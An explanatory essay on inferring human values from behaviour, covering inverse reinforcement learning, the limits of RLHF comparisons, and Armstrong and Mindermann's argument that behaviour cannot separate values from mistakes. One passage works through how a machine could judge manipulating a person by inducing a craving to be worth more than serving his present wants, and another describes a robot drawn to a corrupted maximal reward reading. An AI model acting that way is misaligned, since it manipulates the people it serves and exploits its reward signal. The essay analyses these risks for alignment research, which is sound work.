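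Deadlines can also make rewards identifiable. Suppose a taxi collects Maya every Sunday at six, wherever she is, and nothing she did beforehand matters after that. Her last choice depends only on immediate rewards, and the choice before it also depends on where she wants to spend the final hour. Cao and colleagues prove a general result about fixed deadlines, which implies that observing these two choices over enough Sundays identifies her rewards up to a constant.

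Meeting the condition is not enough in practice if the environments are too similar. Suppose the gym is locked on only 1% of Maya's trips from home. In theory that identifies her rewards, but sporty Maya would stay at home about 50.2% of the time instead of 50%. An observer would need more than 280,000 of her choices before that gap reached two standard errors, compared with about 20 if the gym were always locked. Cao and colleagues warn that errors in estimating the policies can dominate the calculation when the equations are close to degenerate, as they are here.

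The theorem also assumes that the rewards stay the same when the environment changes, but a new environment that separates old rewards can also introduce new ones. For example, walking to a locked gym may feel different from walking to an open one. If indifferent Maya hates finding the door locked, and this lowers her reward by 1, she will also stay at home 73% of the time, and the observer will wrongly conclude that she is sporty.

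### Fixing one reward in advance

Economists usually can't change the environment, so they rely on anchor actions, whose rewards they treat as known. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) proves that it is also enough to fix the average reward that a reference policy would earn in each state. An anchor action is the special case in which the reference policy always takes the same action.

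This helps when someone has measured what the reference policy achieves. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of medicine, where researchers can use historical records of patients' outcomes to measure rewards relative to standard care. The records replace a guess with data, as long as the recorded outcome is what the decision-maker cared about. A hospital's survival records would give the wrong baseline for a patient who cared more about staying mobile.

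Sometimes an anchor is plausible without any measurement. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of serialised fiction by Lee and colleagues, which sets the reward for giving up on a story to zero. A reader who quits has no later chapters to value. But quitting after a cliffhanger might feel worse than quitting after a dull chapter, and the assumption rules that out.

Rawat and Rust call the anchor assumption "far from innocuous", because a wrong anchor can lead to wrong predictions about a new environment, as it did with the locked gym. They also point to work showing that some predictions are the same whichever of the reward functions that fit the economist uses, so a wrong anchor does not affect them.

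### Choosing where to watch, and keeping every candidate

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for choosing which environments to watch an expert in, from a fixed list. The learner first watches the expert in each environment in turn to get a rough estimate of the rewards. It then picks the environment that would add the most information about rewards that are still uncertain.

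They prove that the worst loss from using the inferred rewards in any listed environment shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. An environment outside the list adds a second error, which more demonstrations can't reduce, because rewards can differ in ways that don't affect behaviour in any listed environment but do in the new one. For example, we could watch Maya in ten cities with open gyms and still learn little about what she would want in a city where the gym is locked.

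In simulated mazes, a version without the first phase did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. This version often chose unsolvable mazes. With every goal walled off, the simulated expert wandered at random, which showed that no square it could reach was better than any other. The guarantees assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert's noise level is known. If the expert is worse than assumed, the error grows in proportion to the shortfall.

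A more cautious approach is to keep every reward function that fits the behaviour. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) do this in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* with several people, none of whom needs to be optimal. The method uses a limit on how far each person's behaviour can fall short of optimal, and keeps a reward function only if everyone is within their limit under it. Adding people can therefore shrink the set of reward functions but not enlarge it.

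Kim and colleagues prove that a group of poor demonstrators can show what good behaviour looks like if they have different strengths and the limits on how badly each one performs are tight enough. Every seriously wrong reward function must make at least one of them look worse than their limit allows.

They tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one. They measured how far the truly best policy fell short of the optimum under the inferred reward function. With one demonstrator the shortfall was 0.389, and with all 20 it was 0.043. A maximum-entropy method barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550, because it gave high rewards to whatever the demonstrators did often, and most of them walked past most of the shortcuts.

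The results were similar for a small language model trained on arithmetic problems, using five demonstrators each limited to one of five tools. The inferred reward favoured the correct response over a nearly correct one 75% of the time. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32% across the tests, which is worse than giving every response the same reward.

The engineer still has to choose a reward function from the surviving set and supply the limits. The set always includes the reward function that values everything equally, so Kim and colleagues pick the reward function that most separates the demonstrators from a policy they assume to be worse. When nobody knows the limits, they suggest treating them as settings to tune. For Bob, setting the limit would mean assuming something about how much he loses by smoking, which is what the observer was trying to find out.

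### Asking as well as watching

People also answer questions, give instructions and switch machines off. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats all of these as choices. The observer specifies the options the person could have chosen and what each option means for the machine's behaviour, then applies the noisy rationality formula. Someone who switches off a robot could have left it alone, so the robot should infer that stopping was probably better than what it was about to do. Someone who says "Do not go over the water" has chosen that sentence over others, and the observer translates it into the set of routes that avoid water.

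Comparisons are the simplest case. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the total rewards of two courses of events, the person prefers the first with probability

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{\beta r_1}}{e^{\beta r_1} + e^{\beta r_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (r_1 - r_2)}}$$

Asking Maya whether she would rather have an hour at home or an hour at the gym can distinguish indifferent Maya from sporty Maya, which watching her at an open gym could not. With $\beta = 1$, indifferent Maya picks each half the time, while sporty Maya picks the gym 73% of the time because an hour there is worth 1 more to her. If she compares enough pairs, the observer can recover all her rewards up to a constant.

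But the observer has to know what she is comparing. Being at the gym also puts her in a good position for the next hour. If she takes that into account, the difference is 2 instead of 1, and she picks the gym 88% of the time. An observer who assumes she considers only the current hour would then overestimate how sporty she is.

The same formula limits what a reward model trained on comparisons, as in RLHF, can determine. The formula depends only on differences in reward, so adding a constant to every reward doesn't change its predictions. If people only compare answers to the same question, a different constant can be added for each question. The model can then rank the answers to each question without showing whether a good answer to one is worth more than a good answer to another. The data also determine only $\beta$ times the reward, so mild preferences reported carefully look the same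 as strong preferences reported carelessly. Comparisons also give no information about anything the options have in common. Jeon and colleagues give the example of two robot paths, one over a rug and one around it. Choosing between them shows what the person thinks about the rug, but not about the destination, because both paths end there.

Statements are harder to weigh because how much they count depends on an interpretation that the observer supplies. The observer who watched Bob smoke for ten days ignored his saying that he wanted to stop. Jeon and colleagues' approach lets the observer count that statement as evidence. If the observer treats it as a choice of ten days without smoking over ten days with it, and uses the same $\beta$, it exactly cancels the ten days of smoking and the odds return to even. If the observer treats it as a choice about the next year, it far outweighs the smoking.

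### Google Maps

The Google Maps system mentioned earlier comes from *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), by Barnes and colleagues. It infers travellers' preferences from trips people made with the app's navigation. The road network has about 200 million states, and the data include each road's length, surface, speed limit and predicted travel time.

The reported improvements in route quality, 15.9% for driving and 24.1% for two-wheelers, are relative increases in how often the recommended route exactly matched the one the traveller took. For driving worldwide, exact matches rose to 50% of trips, from about 43% with a hand-designed rule based on travel time and penalties.

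This supports the case for varied evidence, because Barnes and colleagues treat each destination as a slightly different environment in which the same road preferences apply. But the system didn't have to remove all the ambiguity to succeed. Suppose we give every junction a number for how close it is to the sea, and add the change in that number along each stretch of road to the reward for that stretch. This is potential shaping, so it doesn't change the best route for any trip, and we can't tell from the trips whether people like being near the sea. A navigation app doesn't need this information, since its users have already chosen where to go, but a machine that planned their holidays would.

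The score also measures agreement with what travellers did. If drivers stick to a slow road out of habit, a system that recommends the slow road gets a better score.

### What the observer must already know

All of these methods need a known link between rewards and behaviour. Amin and Singh assume that the agent is optimal, Cao and colleagues assume a particular kind of noise, and Kim and colleagues need a limit on each person's shortfall. Jeon and colleagues need to know what people mean by their choices and how reliably they choose.

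Varied evidence can sometimes expose a wrong assumption. Cao and colleagues' theorem allows for cases where no reward function fits the behaviour in both environments. The observer could then conclude that either the model of the person or the assumption that her rewards stayed the same was false. But some errors go undetected. Suppose Maya is sporty, and every hour she wrongly believes that the gym has just reopened, so she still switches half the time. An observer who assumes she knows it is locked will infer that she is indifferent, and indifference fits her behaviour in both environments perfectly.

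## The view that behaviour alone cannot separate values from mistakes

An observer who saw only Maya's walks couldn't tell what she preferred, because she had a false belief about the locked gym. Some researchers think this problem is completely general, and that no amount of behaviour can show which of a person's actions reflect what she wants and which are mistakes unless the observer adds an assumption that the behaviour doesn't supply.

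### The easy goal inference problem

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagines a machine with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The machine's task is to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano calls this the easy goal inference problem, and he thinks nobody is close to solving it, even for an imaginary person who makes simple decisions in a toy world.

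The table already holds all the evidence an observer could get by watching people in more situations or asking them questions. It has a row for Maya with the gym locked and one for every other environment anyone could put her in. It also has rows for conversations, including what Bob says when a friend asks whether he would like to stop smoking. But no row is labelled as a mistake.

Engineers normally improve a model by making its predictions more accurate, but Christiano points out that a perfectly accurate model of a person only lets a machine mimic that person. If Nora minds walking only a little, a perfect copy of her still waits for the bus 35% of the time, as she does. The machine that walked every time did better because it treated all her waiting as error. If Nora in fact waits on the evenings when her feet hurt, that machine makes her worse off. Both explanations predict that she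 waits 35% of the time, so more accurate predictions can't show which is right.

Any improvement on the person therefore has to come from the model of her mistakes, which determines what the machine should copy and what it should drop. Christiano calls this model "the main affair". The models in use are very simple and mostly add random noise to the observer's readings or to the person's choices. Skalse and Abate note that data generated from the standard models differ observably from human data. Christiano doubts that writing down all the ways people fall short would be any easier than completely modelling human behaviour. Asking what the brain is optimising doesn't help either, because the most principled answer is probably reproductive success, which isn't what Bob wants help with.

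He accepts that simple error models are good enough in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, where people are nearly rational. The success of Google Maps is consistent with this. He doesn't expect these models to work for designing a city or running a company.

### Every reward function fits every policy

Christiano described an unsolved problem but did not show that it was unsolvable. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) supplied a proof in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is a reward function and $p$ is a planner that turns any reward function into a policy. A pair is compatible with an observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. The machine is given $\pi$ and a perfect model of the environment, and has to work out which compatible pair describes the person.

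Their first theorem is that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, some planner $p$ gives $p(R) = \pi$. To prove it, let $p$ be the planner that ignores the reward function and always produces $\pi$.

If Bob can only like or dislike smoking, and only smoke or abstain, there are four possible planners.

| Planner | What Bob does if he likes smoking | What Bob does if he dislikes smoking |
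|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Smokes | Abstains |
| Contrary | Abstains | Smokes |
| Habitual smoker | Smokes | Smokes |
| Habitual abstainer | Abstains | Abstains |

Four planners and two reward functions make eight pairs. Seeing Bob smoke eliminates four. He likes smoking in two of the remaining pairs (with the sensible planner or the smoker's habit) and dislikes it in the other two (with the contrary planner or the smoker's habit). The split is also even for any finite number of policies and reward functions, because each reward function has the same number of planners that lead from it to the observed policy. An observer who starts out thinking all planners are equally likely, whatever the person wants, will therefore learn nothing from Bob's behaviour about what he wants.

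Hardly anyone would consider the contrary planner as likely as the sensible one. But then the observer's opinion about planners is doing the work. Armstrong and Mindermann write the probability of the behaviour, given a reward function, as

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\, P(p)$$

and point out that it has no value until someone supplies $P(p)$, the probability of each planner. Suppose an observer thinks that 90% of people who like smoking smoke every day, and that 30% of people who would rather not smoke do so too, because they are addicted. Bob's smoking then triples the odds that he likes it. The odds don't rise any further if he smokes for another year, because an addiction would last just as long. Noisy rationality gave odds of 22,000 to one after ten days only because it treated every day's smoking as a fresh decision.

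The observer can't check the figure of 30% by counting smokers, since that would require knowing which of them would rather not smoke.

Amin and Singh's experimental ambiguity disappears when the observer sees the person in enough environments. Armstrong and Mindermann present theirs as a further kind of ambiguity, which need not disappear, since $\pi$ can already cover every situation. They also call it an instance of David Hume's principle that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. That comparison is a little loose, because what Bob wants might be a fact about his psychology rather than a claim about what ought to be. The theorem holds either way, so if there is such a fact, his behaviour doesn't determine it.

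### What the ambiguity costs Bob

Suppose smoking is worth 1 to Bob each day and abstaining −1, or the reverse, and a machine controls his supply. He smokes on the days when he has cigarettes. If the machine supplies them with probability $q$, its regret, the value Bob loses compared with the best possible policy, is

$$\text{if he likes smoking: } 1 - \big(q - (1-q)\big) = 2(1-q)$$

$$\text{if he dislikes it: } 1 - \big((1-q) - q\big) = 2q$$

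The two numbers always add up to 2, so whatever the machine does, at least one of them is 1 or more. The lowest regret it can guarantee is 1, which it achieves by tossing a coin every morning. That is half the regret of always doing the wrong thing.

This is a small case of a theorem about robots whose reward signal may be wrong, which *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proved. Suppose the true reward function could be any function with values between 0 and 1, and the signal could be corrupted in any way. For each reward function $R$ that fits what the robot has seen, the mirror image $1 - R$ fits equally well with a different corruption. Whatever the robot does for $t$ steps, its total rewards under the two add up to $t$, so a gain under one is an equal loss under the other. Any policy's worst-case regret is therefore at least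 half that of the worst policy. In the paper's example, a household robot gets the highest possible reading when it stands in the shower. The shower may have short-circuited its sensor, but if the robot bakes cakes instead, the reading for cakes may be the faulty one. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the result to people by treating human behaviour as a corrupted version of the behaviour that would be best for them. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) later proved a similar bound on the share of attainable value that a policy loses in the worst case.

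Expected regret can be lower than the worst case. A machine that is 90% confident that Bob wants to stop smoking can withhold the cigarettes with an expected regret of only 0.2. But it can't derive that 90% from his behaviour without an assumption about his planner.

### Why predicting Bob better does not help

A machine that could predict Bob's actions in every situation, far more accurately than he can, would have his complete policy. Armstrong and Mindermann start by assuming the machine has this policy, so the regret of 1 applies even when its predictions are perfect. The machine therefore can't determine whether to give Bob cigarettes just by predicting him better than he predicts himself.

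This is why Christiano singles out the problem. He expects ordinary progress in AI to produce good predictions of human behaviour, and wants to know what else we would need to separate values from mistakes.

Armstrong makes a related point in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described an "intentional stance", in which we treat something as having beliefs and desires because this helps us predict it. Accurate predictions are a good reason to take that stance, but they are not enough for someone who attributes preferences to a person in order to satisfy them. Attributing the opposite preferences, along with a planner that works against those preferences, would predict the person's behaviour just as well.

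Better predictions can still be useful once we assume which choices reflect a person's values. If we assume that Bob's choices after a good night's sleep show what he values, a machine that predicts those choices accurately will serve him better than one that doesn't. But we can't learn from the predictions whether to count his rested choices or his tired ones.

The gap between prediction and values also matters when a machine can change what people do. Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* describes an agent that presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, then presses a second button until the outsider flips the switch again. Perhaps the agent wants to press the first button and the switch coerces it, or it wants to press the second and the switch frees it, or it is always rational and the switch changes what it wants. We can't determine which is true even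 though we know the agent's entire program.

Advertising raises the same question. If an advertisement gets Bob to buy something, he may want it, or the advertisement may have overridden what he wants. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a machine could find manipulation worthwhile even if it assigns a very low probability to the first explanation. Suppose it can achieve a value of 0.5 by serving Bob's present wants. Alternatively, it can induce a craving and satisfy it perfectly, which has a value of 1 if the craving is what he really wants and 0.497 if his present wants are. If the machine assigns a 1% probability to the craving being what he really wants, manipulating him has an expected value of about 0.502, so it would choose that over serving his present wants.

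### Why simplicity does not exclude the absurd explanations

Results like these are called no free lunch theorems, which roughly mean that no method can do well on every possible problem. They are often harmless in practice. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) explains that a preference for simple patterns, known as Occam's razor, is enough for learning from data with a simple structure. It seems that Occam's razor should also rule out the contrary planner.

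Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object in some fixed programming language. A million nines have low complexity, while a million random digits almost certainly have high complexity. They then construct three degenerate pairs that fit the behaviour but would be useless or dangerous as guides to what the person wants.

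The indifferent planner $p_\pi$ produces $\pi$ whatever the reward function is. The greedy planner $p_g$ takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The reward function $R_\pi$ gives 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. A minus sign in front of a planner negates the reward function it is given, so $-p(R) = p(-R)$, and $-p_g$ always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

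| Pair | What it says about Bob | What a machine maximising this reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| $(p_\pi,\ 0)$ | He wants nothing and acts as he does regardless | Anything at all |
| $(p_g,\ R_\pi)$ | He values everything he does for its own sake | Keep him doing exactly what he does now |
| $(-p_g,\ -R_\pi)$ | He hates everything he does and always picks the worst option | Stop him from doing whatever he would have done |

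If Bob values everything he does for its own sake, then he enjoys smoking and also enjoys saying that he wants to stop. A machine that accepted this account would only copy Bob, which is what Christiano warned about.

These pairs are simple because a short program can build them from any other pair. Given any compatible $(p, R)$, we apply $p$ to $R$ to get $\pi$, and then wrap $\pi$ in a few more instructions. If $K$ stands for complexity and the extra instructions take at most $c$ bits, then

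$$K(p_\pi, 0) \;\leq\; K(p, R) + c \quad \text{for every compatible } (p, R)$$

and the same is true of the other two. Since this holds for the simplest compatible pair too, no explanation of Bob can be more than $c$ bits shorter than the absurd ones. If the simplest takes a million bits and the instructions take 100, each degenerate pair takes at most 1,000,100.

The same reasoning produces a pair that is much harder to recognise as absurd. If $(p, R)$ fits Bob's behaviour, so does $(-p, -R)$, because the two minus signs cancel. If one pair says that Bob loves his children and hates his cough, the other says that he hates his children, loves his cough and acts against both preferences. The complexities of the two pairs also differ by at most $c$ bits. A machine that chose the wrong pair and maximised $-R$ would give Bob the worst life it could.

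Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't remove the problem. Penalising slow programs doesn't rule out the indifferent planner, which runs about as fast as the policy itself. Penalising only complex planners or only complex reward functions fails because one of the two is trivial in each degenerate pair. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect hybrids to survive, such as a model in which Bob wants nothing at weekends and loves everything he does on weekdays.

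These results depend on the programming language, unlike the theorem that every reward function fits every policy. The number $c$ is small only if the language can briefly express operations such as "take the action with the highest reward". Ordinary programming languages can do this with a loop and a comparison. But Armstrong and Mindermann concede that someone could design a language in which the single symbol 0 encodes the sensible account of Bob and everything else has an extremely long encoding. They prove their results for "reasonable" languages, those where $c$ is intuitively low, and acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable in general.

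### Whether the sensible explanation is longer

Even in a reasonable language, a pair within $c$ bits of the simplest may still be longer than it, and a standard simplicity prior halves the probability of a program for every extra bit. If the sensible pair were the shortest and the degenerate ones were 100 bits longer, the prior would make the sensible pair about $10^{30}$ times as probable as each of them. Occam's razor would then be enough to reject the degenerate pairs.

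The case against simplicity therefore also depends on the sensible pair being substantially longer than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture this. They can't prove it because they have no formal definition of "sensible", and they remark that such a definition would probably solve the whole problem.

They give three reasons to believe it. The first is that a sensible account of a person has to describe her biases in great detail. In a well-known experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods. A full account would have to give the size of this effect for each person and product, and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

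They also argue that much of this detail isn't in the behaviour. Americans and Indians explain the same actions differently. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people in the 1970s what the rational choice was in a puzzle about gambles, the answers varied, and some people changed theirs after hearing an argument. An account of Bob's mistakes therefore also contains information about whoever wrote it. Philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to derive people's values from their behaviour, without success.

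The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that none of this establishes the conjecture. A sensible account of Bob may well be enormously complex, but so is Bob's behaviour. If his behaviour comes from values and a planner, the shortest program that reproduces it might work by representing those values and that planner. The degenerate pairs would then contain the sensible pair plus a few extra instructions, making them slightly longer. This is consistent with everything Armstrong and Mindermann prove. The sensible pair does contain information that the behaviour lacks, but that doesn't support the conjecture, because the same is true of any particular way of producing the behaviour.

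Kokotajlo also thinks the argument proves too much, because it would apply equally to physics. Physicists explain the history of the universe by initial conditions and laws, and that division also has degenerate versions. The initial conditions could be an empty void, and the only law could be "and then the following history happens". Physicists haven't found a complete theory either, but few would conclude that Occam's razor can't, in principle, lead to one.

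One reply is that a sensible account of Bob has to produce both his behaviour and a complete list of his mistakes, so it should take more bits than describing his behaviour alone. Kokotajlo answers that this assumes its conclusion, since the list might follow easily from the shortest program for the behaviour. That is possible, but nobody has found a way to extract the list from that program.

The comparison with physics breaks down for a different reason. A pair of minus signs that cancel hardly matters in a physical theory, because theories that predict the same result for every possible experiment are equally good for most purposes. But two accounts of Bob that predict the same behaviour in every situation can still imply different answers about whether to give him cigarettes. The flipped account may be only a few bits longer or shorter than the sensible one, depending on the language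 used to describe them, so the difference in length is a weak basis for decisions about Bob's welfare.

Kokotajlo's criticism undermines the reasons given for the conjecture but doesn't settle whether simplicity is enough. He suspects that it isn't. He expects a good theory of the mind to have many components that don't divide obviously into a planner and a reward function. People would then have to argue about which components a machine should be faithful to and which it should try to surpass.

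### Assuming that people are competent

Another response is to assume that people are reasonably good at getting what they want. In the discussion of Armstrong's essay, one reader proposes looking for a simple reward function that the person's behaviour serves much better than random behaviour would. This rules out the interpretations in which Bob wants nothing or always picks the worst option.

Researchers have made the idea precise. According to MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, a 2018 method by Laurent Orseau and others combines a prior that favours simple goals with a model of an agent that usually takes the best action and occasionally acts at random. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, uses a different rule in a proposal that *PreDCA* explains. It scores each candidate reward function $U$ by

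$$P(U) \;\propto\; \frac{2^{-K(U)}}{P(\text{a random policy does at least as well as the person, according to } U)}$$

Simple reward functions score higher, and so do those by which the person's behaviour is hard to match by luck.

Suppose Bob smokes every day for ten days, a random policy tosses a coin each day to decide whether to smoke, and "smoking is good" and "smoking is bad" are equally simple. If smoking is good, a random policy has one chance in 1,024 of doing as well as Bob. If smoking is bad, every policy does at least as well as he does. The rule therefore favours "smoking is good" by 1,024 to one. This breaks the tie between a reward function and its opposite, but gives the wrong answer if Bob is addicted.

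More of Bob's behaviour might correct this. Say he also chose to throw away a packet of cigarettes on 15 other occasions. Of his 25 choices, 15 now serve the aim of stopping and ten serve the aim of smoking. If we count them equally, a random policy would do at least as well as Bob at stopping 21% of the time and at smoking 89% of the time, so the rule now favours "smoking is bad" by about four to one. But someone had to decide that throwing away a packet counts as much as a day's smoking. If each day's smoking counted as 20 choices, one per cigarette, the rule would again favour the conclusion that he likes smoking.

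Kosoy defends treating irrationality as separate from preference. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), she observes that we recognise irrational behaviour as irrational, and that learning about it makes us behave differently. She takes this as a sign that such behaviour comes from limited computation, limited information or noise. That is plausible for arithmetic errors but fits Bob less well, because he still smokes despite having known for years that he would be better off if he stopped. In discussion of the agenda, Kosoy says she expects a version of her measure that ignores limits on computing time to be only a toy model.

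Favouring competence or simplicity can also lead an observer to the wrong goals. According to a reply in *it is perfectly valid for programmers to use their own assumptions*, a preference for simple values pushes an observer towards concluding that people have no values. The reader who proposed using competence admits that it tends to pick out goals that are merely useful for many purposes, so someone who saves diligently for her children's education might appear to want money for its own sake.

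Armstrong and a critic in the discussion of his essay disagree about how many such assumptions would be enough. The critic thinks a modest number of obvious ones might be. He had picked up a knife that morning and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, and he argues that this rules out any account on which he would have preferred the stabbing. A large collection of such cases should make the proportion of dangerous accounts small. Armstrong replies that ruling out a few absurd accounts is easy, but vastly many others remain, and the critic would end up specifying the right answer by hand. Neither gives a calculation that would settle the dispute, but both accept that an observer needs some assumptions beyond the behaviour itself.

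### How people read each other

People seem to routinely make inferences that the theorem rules out. Most of us can tell when a friend is angry or hungry, and whether she meant to knock over the glass. The theorem applies to human observers too, so if behaviour and simplicity aren't enough, people must be using something else.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share normative assumptions, their term for beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone can't supply these beliefs. Because they hold similar assumptions, two strangers watching the same man can agree that drink is impairing his judgement.

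Armstrong develops this in *Figuring out what Alice wants*, with an example from the 2018 paper. Alice is playing poker against a man. Only one unlikely hand could beat hers, but he has been betting with great confidence. She calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out that she will probably win, or she may be in love with him, want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that she will lose.

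Armstrong agrees that seeing how Alice reacts when he flirts with her, or hearing what she tells her closest friends, would convince us, but only because we already assume a lot about how people in love behave and when they tell their friends the truth. No observation rules out another possible Alice, who wants only love and yet acts in every situation exactly as a lover of money would. We ignore her because she doesn't fit our idea of a human being.

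The same applies to the objection that speech gives direct evidence of people's values and mistakes, as when someone says "if I were more rational, I would be exercising". Speaking is also behaviour, and the machine's table already contains every sentence that Bob would say. Treating "I want to stop" as a true report, rather than as something he says to please his doctor, requires a normative assumption.

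Armstrong is optimistic about the problem, which he calls "impossible in theory, but doable in practice", because a machine could learn the assumptions people already make about one another instead of deriving them from first principles. Those assumptions would apply to everyone, whereas learning one person's values doesn't reveal anyone else's.

A critic in the discussion of *Figuring out what Alice wants* objects that this only moves the difficulty, because the assumptions in people's heads are as hard to identify from behaviour as their values are. Armstrong accepts that extracting the assumptions is no easier, but he doesn't think either task is hopeless, partly because researchers could study how the brain produces behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. The critic also points out that a machine that copied our way of judging others would copy our errors. If Bob's friends all think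 he smokes because he enjoys it, but would change their minds if they understood addiction, a machine that learned from their present judgements would keep buying him cigarettes.

This second objection seems more serious. Even if observers agreed perfectly about Bob, that would show only that they share assumptions, and those assumptions could be wrong.

Even so, Armstrong and Mindermann don't think inferring preferences is hopeless. They see a large space to explore between noisy rationality, which assumes too much about people, and simplicity alone, which assumes too little. They hope that minimal assumptions about the planner and the reward function would let a machine infer the rest from enough data. They cite a promising first attempt, a method that starts by treating a person as noisily rational, then adjusts its model of her planner to fit her systematic mistakes.

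## The view that human mistakes can be modelled and corrected for

Some researchers think an observer can infer what people value well enough for practical purposes by building knowledge of human mistakes into the behavioural model. The theorem that every reward function fits every policy doesn't apply to an observer who already has some of this knowledge, and psychologists have a good deal of it. They know that people put off unpleasant tasks, give in to nearby temptations and underestimate how long work will take. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021), a review for robot designers, points out that cognitive scientists describe decisions with mathematics that engineers already use. It also covers work that explains biases as bounded optimality, meaning that people do about as well as they can with limited time and brainpower. If that is right, human mistakes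 follow from limits that scientists can study.

### Alice and her deadline

One well-studied bias is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward $d$ days away counts for $1/(1+kd)$ of its value, where $k$ measures impatience. A person with $k = 1$ prefers \$100 now to \$110 tomorrow, which feels like \$55. But she prefers \$110 in 31 days (\$3.44) to \$100 in 30 days (\$3.23), so she plans to wait for the extra \$10, then changes her mind when the thirtieth day arrives. Nora would never change her mind this way, because her rewards shrank by the same factor at every step.

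In 2017, Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans used an example of procrastination to show what happens when an observer leaves this bias out. A different Alice has nine days to write a paper. Writing it takes one day and lowers her utility by 1, the reward comes later, and there is a tiny penalty for each day of delay. She waits until the ninth day. The observer wants to know how much she values the finished paper.

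Suppose the reward is worth 3.6 to her and arrives two days after she does the work, and $k = 1$. If we leave out the tiny penalty, her options look like this each morning.

| When she would write | Cost as she feels it | Reward as she feels it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.20 |
| Tomorrow | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| The day after | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.39 |

Until the ninth day, the best plan is always to write tomorrow. On the ninth day she can no longer wait, and writing that day is still better than never writing, so she writes.

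Suppose an observer initially thinks the paper is equally likely to be worth 3.6 or nothing to Alice, and assumes that she is noisily rational with few random errors ($\beta = 10$). If Alice were rational in this sense and wanted the paper, she would gain nothing by putting it off, so she would wait at most half the time. If she thought it worthless, she would almost always wait. Each day of delay therefore at least doubles the odds that she doesn't care, and after six days they are at least 64 to one.

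A second observer gives even odds that Alice discounts hyperbolically, as in the table. If she does, she waits 88% of the time even when she wants the paper, so six days of waiting are not very surprising. This observer ends up at only about four to one.

Steinhardt and Evans ran a fuller version in which the observer also had to infer how noisy Alice was and how strongly she discounted. After six days, the observer who assumed noisy rationality was very confident that finishing the paper was worth less to her than the work it took. When she finished it on the last day, that observer attributed all her behaviour to randomness, and its estimate of the paper's value to her returned roughly to where it had started. The observer who allowed for discounting never became confident that she didn't care about the paper. A machine that reasoned like the first observer might drop the paper from her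 to-do list, while one that reasoned like the second might help her start today.

### Doughnuts on the way to the café

Evans and colleagues extended this idea to several kinds of mistake at once. Their observer considers every combination of a reward function $R$, the person's beliefs $b$, her type $Y$, her impatience $k$ and her reliability $\beta$, and applies Bayes' theorem to all of them together:

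$$P(R, b, Y, k, \beta \mid D) \;\propto\; P(D \mid R, b, Y, k, \beta)\; P(R, b, Y, k, \beta)$$

The type specifies whether she discounts hyperbolically and, if so, whether she knows it. A naive discounter expects to stick to her plans, while a sophisticated one predicts her lapses and plans around them.

In one example, someone walks across town to eat. A naive walker sets off for the vegetarian café by the shortest route, which passes a doughnut shop, and goes in. This was a poor plan whatever she wanted, because another branch of the same doughnut shop was closer to where she started. Random error could explain her choice, but only if there was a lot of it. If the explanation is naivety, she must prefer the café, or she wouldn't have set out for it, but not by so much that she could resist the doughnuts once they were near. A sophisticated walker with similar tastes takes a longer route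 that avoids the shop.

Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with the judgements of human volunteers. In one experiment, 120 people who knew that the walker had accurate information, and had seen her choose the café before, rated several explanations of each route. They rated giving in to temptation highest for the first walker and avoiding temptation highest for the second. In another experiment, 71 people wrote their own explanations without this background. The three leading explanations for each route were the same for the model and the volunteers, with false beliefs and simple preferences ranked above temptation in both cases.

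In a third experiment, the walker ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once, by the long route. The model gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café, and 54% of the 50 volunteers agreed. A version without hyperbolic discounting inferred that she preferred doughnuts. This supports the idea that people don't simply assume that someone's most frequent choice is her favourite. But the 54% has a margin of error of seven points, so an even split isn't ruled out. The comparison also tests whether the model infers preferences as people do, not whether either is right about the walker. Evans and colleagues list finding an alternative to human judgement as a priority for further work.

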